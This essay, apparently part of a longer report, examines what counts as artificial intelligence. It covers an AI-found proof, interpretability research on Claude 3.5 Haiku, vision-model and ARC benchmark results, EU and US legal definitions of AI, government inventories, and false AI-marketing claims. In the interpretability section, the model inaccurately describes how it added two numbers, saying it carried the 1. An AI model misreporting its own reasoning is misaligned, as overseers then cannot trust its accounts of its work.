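The best account of the AI proof's content comes from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "some alien craziness".

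A code, in this area, is a way of writing down a colour with enough repetition that reading a few places can reveal a mistake. The standard "long code" has one bit for every possible set of colours, which records whether the chosen colour is in that set, so ten colours need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 bits. A "noise test" reads two bits whose sets are almost the same and checks that they agree, as they usually will if the code is written correctly. The AI proof uses a noise test, but its code is built recursively and differs from both the long code and the later "short code". The release also contained direct proofs of the main consequences, including the one for Max-Cut, that do not rely on the conjecture.

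Moshkovitz harshly criticised the writing. The paper cited earlier work without explaining how that work could be used when other results seemed to rule this out, and many of its citations were irrelevant. She needed another AI model's help to read it. The proof checker Lean, which verifies every step mechanically, had certified the result, but the day after the release hardly any human understood it.

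In 2021 Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they stitch together pieces of text from their training data without any reference to meaning. The view of these models as pattern recognisers did not predict the proof, which needed an object that was not in the training data. The plan of combining a code with a noise test was already in the literature, so a critic can fairly say that the model worked within a known framework and supplied the missing part. But most human mathematics is like that too, and experts had looked for the missing part for over twenty years.

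It was not a single lucky result. The next month Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson (2026) announced the proof under the ironic title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and then had to explain to angry readers that the title was a joke.

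### Planning a rhyme

A proof shows what a model can do, but not how it does it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examines how a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, works internally. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal calculations using "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognisable idea. They then traced which features affected which others, and checked their conclusions by strengthening or weakening features in the original model.

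In one test, researchers gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written the first word of the second line. The researchers had expected the model, which writes one token at a time, to start the line without a plan and look for a rhyme at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green". They repeated this kind of insertion with 25 poems, and about 70% of the lines ended with the inserted word.

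In another test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model worked through an intermediate step to reach Austin, rather than relying only on a memorised association between the two cities. Features for Texas were active at that step, and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered Sacramento.

The study also contains good evidence for the view that networks only recognise patterns. To add 36 and 59, the model used one route to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out the last digit, with features that behaved like entries in a stored table (a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5). Combining these recognised patterns produced the right answer. When asked how it had done the sum, the model said it had carried the 1, as children learn to do in school, which was incorrect.

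The researchers found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the prompts they could explain may be unusually simple. The study is therefore strong evidence that such models sometimes plan and use intermediate steps, but it gives little indication of how often. It also shows that a model can look ahead even though it chooses one token at a time.

### Stripes, hidden shapes and new games

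General models have also failed at tasks that a child would find easy. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed leading models pictures of familiar things with a small change, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three. Asked to count the stripes, the models usually answered three. Across seven kinds of picture, including animals with an extra leg, their counts were right 17% of the time on average. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which suggests that the background helped to trigger the familiar answer.

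This is the same error as transcribing "recieve" as "receive", and the pattern-recognition view predicts it. The models had learned what such a logo normally looks like, and this outweighed what was in the picture.

Lu and colleagues tested models on pictures of ordinary scenes whose parts together formed one of 16 large, simple shapes. GPT-4o named the hidden shape 15% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21%, although they were told to look for one. The small network trained on photographs that gradually became sharper scored 36%. Both general models are now old, so their scores may not reflect those of current models.

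The best-known tests on unfamiliar problems are the ARC puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and a new grid. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should not help. GPT-4o solved about 5% of them in 2024. At the end of that year OpenAI's o3, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, solved 76%.

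Chollet's group released a harder version of the ARC test in March 2025, and the best systems scored below 10%. Eleven months later a version of Google's Gemini 3 scored 85%. The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small video games without instructions. People could solve all of them, but the leading models scored below 1% at release. The scoring is strict, since a program that takes ten times as many moves as a person gets only about 1% for that level. Even so, the result suggests a problem similar to the one Lake and colleagues described with Frostbite, that a network needs far more practice than a person to learn a new game.

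The pattern-recognition view correctly predicted that models would do badly on each new version of the test, but not that they would then master the first two. A low score on the third version in its first month is therefore poor evidence of a permanent limit.

### Search and checking

Defenders of the pattern-recognition view can reply that the successes come from combining recognition with a separate checking procedure. A network proposes many possible proofs, programs or puzzle solutions, and the procedure throws out the bad ones. On this account, any intelligence is in the search and the checking.

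This view has some merit. Lean rejects any proof with a gap, and without it the mathematical results would be less reliable. According to Huxiu, OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and patched 14 others. Aaronson reported that by late November several AI results without Lean certificates had needed retracting, but none with certificates had. The results were also selected from a larger set of attempts. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company's model tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372, or about 9%.

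But a proof checker cannot generate proofs, and trying every possible proof would be as hopeless as waiting for Hofstadter's printer of random patterns to produce an A. If the model found the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by search, its suggestions must have been extremely good.

The available evidence also suggests that the search was modest. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent, and OpenAI put the average computing use at about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. Lean cannot have guided every proof, because OpenAI released some results before it had Lean versions of them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that some of these results "could have issues".

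The o3 results on the ARC puzzles give a rough measure of what brute repetition adds. With 6 attempts at each puzzle, o3 solved 76%, and with 1,024 attempts it solved 88%. That is 12 points for about 170 times as many attempts. (The comparison with GPT-4o's 5% is less clean, because o3 had trained on some of the public puzzles.)

In AlphaGo Zero, engineers wrote the search procedure and the network suggested moves, so it made sense to credit the two separately. When a model works on a proof from a single prompt, it writes down an idea, looks for a flaw, drops the idea and tries another, and the network chooses each of these steps. So if pattern recognition lacks search and checking, these networks now do much of both. Someone who holds that they only recognise patterns can still call each choice recognition, but the term then has to include finding a proof that experts could not find.

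The reply is more useful for explaining where models do badly. Proofs, software and ARC grids can be checked easily and reliably, so developers can reward right answers during training. When a model reads a faded letter, no comparable check detects a sentence it has added that is not on the page. If the lack of a check causes such errors, training with automatic checks should reduce them. The Allen Institute tried this with olmOCR 2, rewarding the model for passing checks on artificial documents whose text was known in advance. Its scores improved most on formulas, tables and pages with several columns, where such checks are easy to write.

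## How laws, governments and the public decide what counts as AI

Legislators have had to define AI before researchers have agreed on what intelligence is. A company that sells a character reader needs to know whether a law on AI applies to the product, and a government office that uses one needs to know whether to report it. In practice, the answer depends mostly on how the program was built and hardly at all on whether it is intelligent.

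### The European definition

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system in Article 3(1) as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after people start using it, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs may be predictions, recommendations, decisions or content such as text, and they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

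Most of these conditions exclude almost nothing. All software runs on machines. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a program is autonomous enough if it can produce an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly, even if a person supplies the input. Adapting is optional because the Act states only that a system "may" adapt. An office scanner that turns a page into text could meet all these conditions, whatever method it used.

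The Commission, the EU's executive body, applies the word "infers" both to how people build a system and to how it runs, and accepts two kinds of technique. In machine learning, the system learns from data how to do its task, as a spam filter does from emails that people have labelled. In approaches based on logic or knowledge, experts write down facts and rules, and the program draws conclusions from them. A program that only follows fixed rules written by people, such as an ordinary spreadsheet, does not count as AI.

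The Commission describes four kinds of program that fall outside the definition. The first speeds up established methods of mathematical optimisation, and the second does basic data processing, such as filtering a database. The third uses "classical heuristics", which are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer. The fourth makes very simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast.

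The example of a classical heuristic is a chess program that uses minimax, a search that assumes the opponent will always make the best reply, and that scores positions without having learned from data. Deep Blue, one of the most famous machines in the history of AI, worked largely in this way, so it would probably not count as AI. By contrast, *Understanding AI* (2024), a background paper by legislative staff for a California State Assembly committee, describes Deep Blue as symbolic AI and therefore as "a form of AI".

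The Commission's text is inconsistent on this point. It lists search methods among the techniques of knowledge-based AI, and minimax is a search method. It gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but sixteen paragraphs later it refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". It includes pattern recognition among the techniques of classical heuristics, although the spam filters and image classifiers it lists as AI systems also recognise patterns.

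In paragraph 42 of its guidelines, the Commission suggests that a system may be only basic data processing if people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". This comes close to making the AI effect a legal rule, since a technique could stop counting as AI because people have used it for a long time. But the Commission calls long use only an indication, and mentions it in a passage about optimisation.

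The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, called this reasoning bizarre in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It argued that how long a system has been in use should be irrelevant. It also pointed to the Act's preamble, under which a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables learning, reasoning or modelling.

ICCL's main worry was logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up weighted measurements, as the Perceptron did, and turns the sum into a probability. Paragraph 42 lists it among the established methods outside the definition. ICCL reads the exclusion as covering only programs that make optimisation faster, so a logistic regression that helps decide who receives public benefits would still count as AI. This is the better reading, because otherwise an agency could escape the law by making the same decisions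 with an older method.

The version of the Commission's guidelines dated July 29, 2025 still contains the sentences that ICCL criticized in February. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

### Three character readers under the European rules

The readers described earlier make a good test of the definition, because they do the same job by different methods.

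If an engineer draws one template for each of the ten digits, a program that compares images with those templates is very probably not AI, because it has learned nothing and a person wrote its only rule. A lawyer could argue that the templates are knowledge that a person encoded, and that the Commission lists "matching" among the operations with which knowledge-based systems reason. But by that argument, a program that compares a typed password with a stored one could also count as AI, and a court is unlikely to want that.

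Now suppose the engineer makes each template by averaging a thousand scanned examples of that digit. The program that reads the page is the same as before, but the templates now come from labelled data, which is what the Commission means by supervised learning. But the Commission also excludes any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", and most of its examples of such rules are averages, so it is unclear whether this program counts as AI.

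A support vector machine (SVM) that reads digits should count as AI. It learns from labelled images, and the Commission gives image classifiers trained this way as an example of AI. The argument against it from paragraph 42 is that SVMs have been reading digits since the early 1990s. Training an SVM means solving an optimisation problem, but the finished program is meant to read digits, so the passage on optimisation does not fit it well.

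The exclusion of simple predictors is harder to apply to the SVM, because the result depends on what people use the program for. On handwritten digits from the mail, a linear classifier made nearly three times as many errors as the SVM of Cortes and Vapnik, so a basic rule could not match its performance. On clean digits in a single typeface, averaged templates might do just as well. Read literally, the guidelines would then make the same SVM an AI system when it reads envelopes but not when it reads printed invoices. The Commission wants authorities to assess each system on its own characteristics, but it can hardly have intended this result.

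A vision-language model counts as AI under any interpretation. It is a deep neural network that generates content, and it learned partly by predicting the next token, which the Commission gives as an example of machine learning.

The guidelines do not address programs written by chatbots, which are increasingly common. The preamble excludes programs with rules "defined solely by natural persons". If a programmer asks a chatbot to write a template matcher, the exclusion does not literally apply, because a person did not define the rules alone. Yet the program could be identical to one that a person typed in the 1970s. It would be odd to call only one of them AI, and a court could avoid this by asking whether the program itself learns or reasons.

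### What the label means for a company in Europe

It matters little whether most character readers count as AI. The Commission says that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act, although companies that provide or use AI systems must take some steps to support their staff's understanding of AI. The heavy obligations apply to "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public assistance.

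The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that a system must qualify as AI before it can be high-risk. A character reader that qualifies as AI may still be exempt from the high-risk category. The law firm Freshfields describes an exemption for AI systems that perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured data into structured data or sorting documents into categories. Reading a scanned application form into a database fits that description almost exactly. The company that provides the system decides whether the exemption applies, under the supervision of national authorities.

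A general assistant that uses a vision-language model to read the same form may be high-risk even when a specialised reader is not. Under the 2026 draft, if a company presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, authorities will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept its definition of an AI system. The amending text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes the meaning of "safety component" and adds terms for company size. Legislators also postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* adds that a product will not automatically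 face these obligations just because it uses AI to help its users or to run more efficiently, provided that a failure would not endanger health or safety. Legislators thus reduced the burden on some routine AI while still counting it as AI.

### The American definition

US federal agencies use a definition of AI from the defence law for fiscal year 2019, which Congress passed in 2018. The definition lists several kinds of AI, including systems that can learn from experience and systems that solve "tasks requiring human-like perception". That phrase has the same weakness as the shifting definitions that Schank and Bundy discussed.

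The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, gave them firmer instructions in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. Under the memorandum, machine learning counts as AI. Systems that only follow rules defined by people do not, and neither do systems that learn only by repeating an observed practice exactly. This excludes robotic process automation, office software that replays the steps a clerk would take.

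OMB also wrote that "no system should be considered too simple" to count as AI because it has few parameters or little training data. The Commission, by contrast, excludes simple predictors. For an American agency, a logistic regression with six weights counts as AI, even though statisticians have long used the method.

| Program | European Commission guidelines | OMB memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Template matcher with hand-drawn templates | Very probably not AI | Not AI |
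| Template matcher with averaged templates | Unclear | Probably AI |
| SVM digit reader | AI, on the better reading | AI |
| Vision-language model | AI | AI |
| Chess program with minimax and hand-written scoring | Not AI | Not AI |

The two authorities agree about most of these programs and disagree mainly about very simple ones that learn from data. In both places, whether a program learned from examples matters more than how well it recognizes characters.

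OMB's memorandum also has a separate definition of an "AI system", taken from a different law. The definition excludes common commercial products with AI inside them, such as word processors and map navigation.

### What agencies report

American agencies must publish an inventory of their uses of AI every year. For 2025, 56 agencies listed 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The total for the year before was 1,757. The agencies classed 445 of the 2025 uses, about one in eight, as "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

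Part of this growth comes from better counting. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* had 241 entries for 2024, up 1,507% in one year, which implies 15 entries in 2023. The department is unlikely to have acquired sixteen times as much AI in a year, and it attributes the quality of the new list to rigorous data collection. Agencies have also been unsure what belongs on the lists. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

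The total also leaves out much routine use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 common uses that an agency may report collectively, including unlocking a phone by face recognition, sorting incoming email, transcribing meetings, planning routes with map applications and using AI tools in word processors. OMB explains that reporting on so much commercial software individually would not be feasible, but that the law does not allow agencies to omit these uses entirely. It advises agencies that are unsure whether to report something to generally include it.

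Maps and word processors appear on the list of AI uses, although the definition of an "AI system" excludes them. This is because OMB asks agencies about uses of AI and not only about AI systems. In *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a small agency that hears disputes about workplace safety, reported using AI-assisted tools in word processors through Microsoft 365. It reported not using AI for several other tasks, such as generating first drafts and summarising long reports.

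OMB still calls face unlocking AI, although it treats the feature as too ordinary to describe in detail. If official language followed the AI effect, face unlocking would be likely to lose the name, since it works, it is cheap and hundreds of millions of people have stopped noticing it.

Character readers also appear in the inventories. Government Executive lists text identification among the common uses in 2025. A clearer example is "Handwriting recognition from forms" in the Social Security Administration's 2023 inventory, which the agency described as AI that performs OCR on handwritten entries in standard forms, partly to supply a robotic process automation project. Under the 2025 memorandum, a handwriting reader that learned from examples would count as AI, but the automation that uses its results would not. The Department of Labor has also listed a machine learning model that extracts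 data from scanned benefits forms.

Neither entry shows that agencies regard all OCR as AI. The people compiling the inventories may never have considered scanners with conventional character readers. But the fact that character recognition works has clearly not led agencies to stop classifying it as AI.

Software that reads forms also need not be high-impact, even when the form is an application for benefits. OMB notes that AI may be part of the process that leads to an important decision without being a principal basis for it. The software's role is small if a clerk checks the transcription and another program applies the eligibility rules, but that is much harder to argue when an unnoticed misreading of someone's income decides the case.

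### Calculators and spell-checkers

Many legal definitions are much looser than the European and American ones. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (*Wayne Law Review*, 2025), Paul Weitzel examined 100 laws, strategies and agreements from 62 countries and international bodies. He concluded that a quarter of the jurisdictions define AI broadly enough to include a dollar-store calculator or, in the abstract's example, a sundial.

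Many definitions of AI use several broad conditions that together exclude little. A definition may require a system to be "engineered", which a sundial is, because people design it using astronomy. Other common conditions are that a system should act autonomously and generate output. A calculator arguably does both when it receives 47 × 68 and returns 3,196 without further help.

Inference and learning are the conditions most likely to exclude a calculator, but many policies lack one or both. Of the 100 policies, 32 have no definition at all. Among the other 68, Weitzel found autonomy or decision-making in 54, learning or adapting in 46, and inference or reasoning in only 31. The Commission cites an international standard that defines inference as reasoning that derives conclusions from known premises. A calculator's answer follows from the numbers and the rules of arithmetic, so the word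 "infers" does not exclude it without the preamble and the guidelines.

Weitzel found 36 policies that define AI by comparing machines with people in some way, and argues that such definitions include weak programs that merely seem human. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, searched for keywords and followed rules that fit on a page and a half, yet some people believed it was intelligent. These definitions might also exclude a powerful system with abilities unlike ours.

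Weitzel collected the policies from news reports, trackers, law firms and searches, so they are not a complete or random sample, and one person did all the coding. Courts also tend to consider a law's purpose, so a judge is unlikely to apply an AI law to sundials. The figure of a quarter is best read as a measure of careless drafting.

Weitzel's point about the word "system" matters more in practice for character readers. None of the policies defines the word, although 48 use it. Programs routinely depend on other programs. Weitzel imagines a hiring app, which is high-risk in the EU, that consults a weather app to estimate the demand for outdoor workers. It is unclear whether the weather app becomes part of the high-risk system. The same question arises when a larger program uses a character reader to read job applications.

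American states have tried to avoid absurd results by listing ordinary software. A committee draft in the South Dakota Legislature, *An Act to define artificial intelligence and other associated terms* (2025), names calculators, spreadsheets, databases, spam filters and spell-checkers. It excludes them only from "high-risk artificial intelligence", so they can still count as AI. The exclusion does not apply if they make, or are a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about something like housing, insurance or a job. The law Colorado passed in 2024 had a very similar list with the same limits.

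A calculator still does not count as AI in these states, because the draft's general definition requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs. Drafters often exclude things that were never covered, to be safe. But a modern spell-checker that learned from text probably does meet the definition, and the list does not change that. California's privacy regulator went a little further, excluding spell-checkers, calculators and spreadsheets from the whole category of "automated decisionmaking technology", but only if they do not replace human decision-making.

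### What the public calls AI

Surveys suggest that many people apply the term AI more narrowly than legislators do. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center asked roughly 11,000 American adults to pick out the use of AI from several options in each of six everyday settings. For fitness trackers, 68% correctly chose the analysis of exercise and sleep. For customer service, 65% chose a chatbot that answers questions immediately. Only 51% knew that an email service uses AI when it classifies a message as spam, and 30% answered all six correctly.

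The low figure for spam filters fits the AI effect, since they are among the oldest and most familiar of these products. However, each person answered the survey only once, so the results don't show whether more people would have called spam filtering AI when it was new. Some people may never have thought about how spam filters work.

Late in 2024 Gallup surveyed nearly 4,000 American adults about six kinds of product, including streaming services, online shops, navigation apps and weather apps. It reported that 99% had used at least one of them in the past week and that 64% did not realise they were using AI. The second figure depends on Gallup's decision about what counts as AI. The law that OMB cites gives map navigation as an example of a product that is not an AI system, and the Commission excludes systems that use machine learning only to speed up physics-based weather models. Some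 respondents who thought they were not using AI may have been right under these definitions.

Neither survey asked about character readers, and neither separated what people believe about a task from what they believe about the method.

### False claims to use AI

Companies usually benefit when the term "AI" is used broadly. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies and found evidence that AI was important to the product in only about 60% of them. Third parties, such as the operators of business databases, had often applied the label. The companies had little reason to object, since MMC also found that AI start-ups raised 15% to 50% more per funding round than other software companies.

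In 2023, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, warned companies against exaggerated claims about AI. They described AI as an ambiguous term with many possible definitions, but said it was certainly "a marketing term". They added that using an AI tool to develop a product does not mean that the product contains AI. On that view, the template matcher written by a chatbot should not be sold as AI.

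Authorities have brought several cases over misleading claims about AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000. One of them, Delphia, had told clients that it used AI to analyse their personal data when choosing investments, but it had not used their data this way. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by claiming that its product for taking drive-through restaurant orders removed the need for human order-takers. People were helping with the great majority of orders.

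In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. The app was supposed to complete online purchases automatically, but prosecutors alleged that the share it completed automatically was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines were filling in the forms by hand.

These cases did not require anyone to decide where AI begins, because a person typing in an order does not count as AI under any definition. The FTC's case against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", was about how well its service worked. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

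A company that sold an SVM digit reader as "AI-powered" would be much harder to prosecute, as long as it did not exaggerate what the product could do. The product learned from data, so it meets OMB's definition and probably the EU's. The same company might still have reason to tell a European authority that its product is only long-established, basic data processing. It would then have to be careful about its advertising, because the Commission's 2026 draft treats promotional material as evidence of what a system is for.
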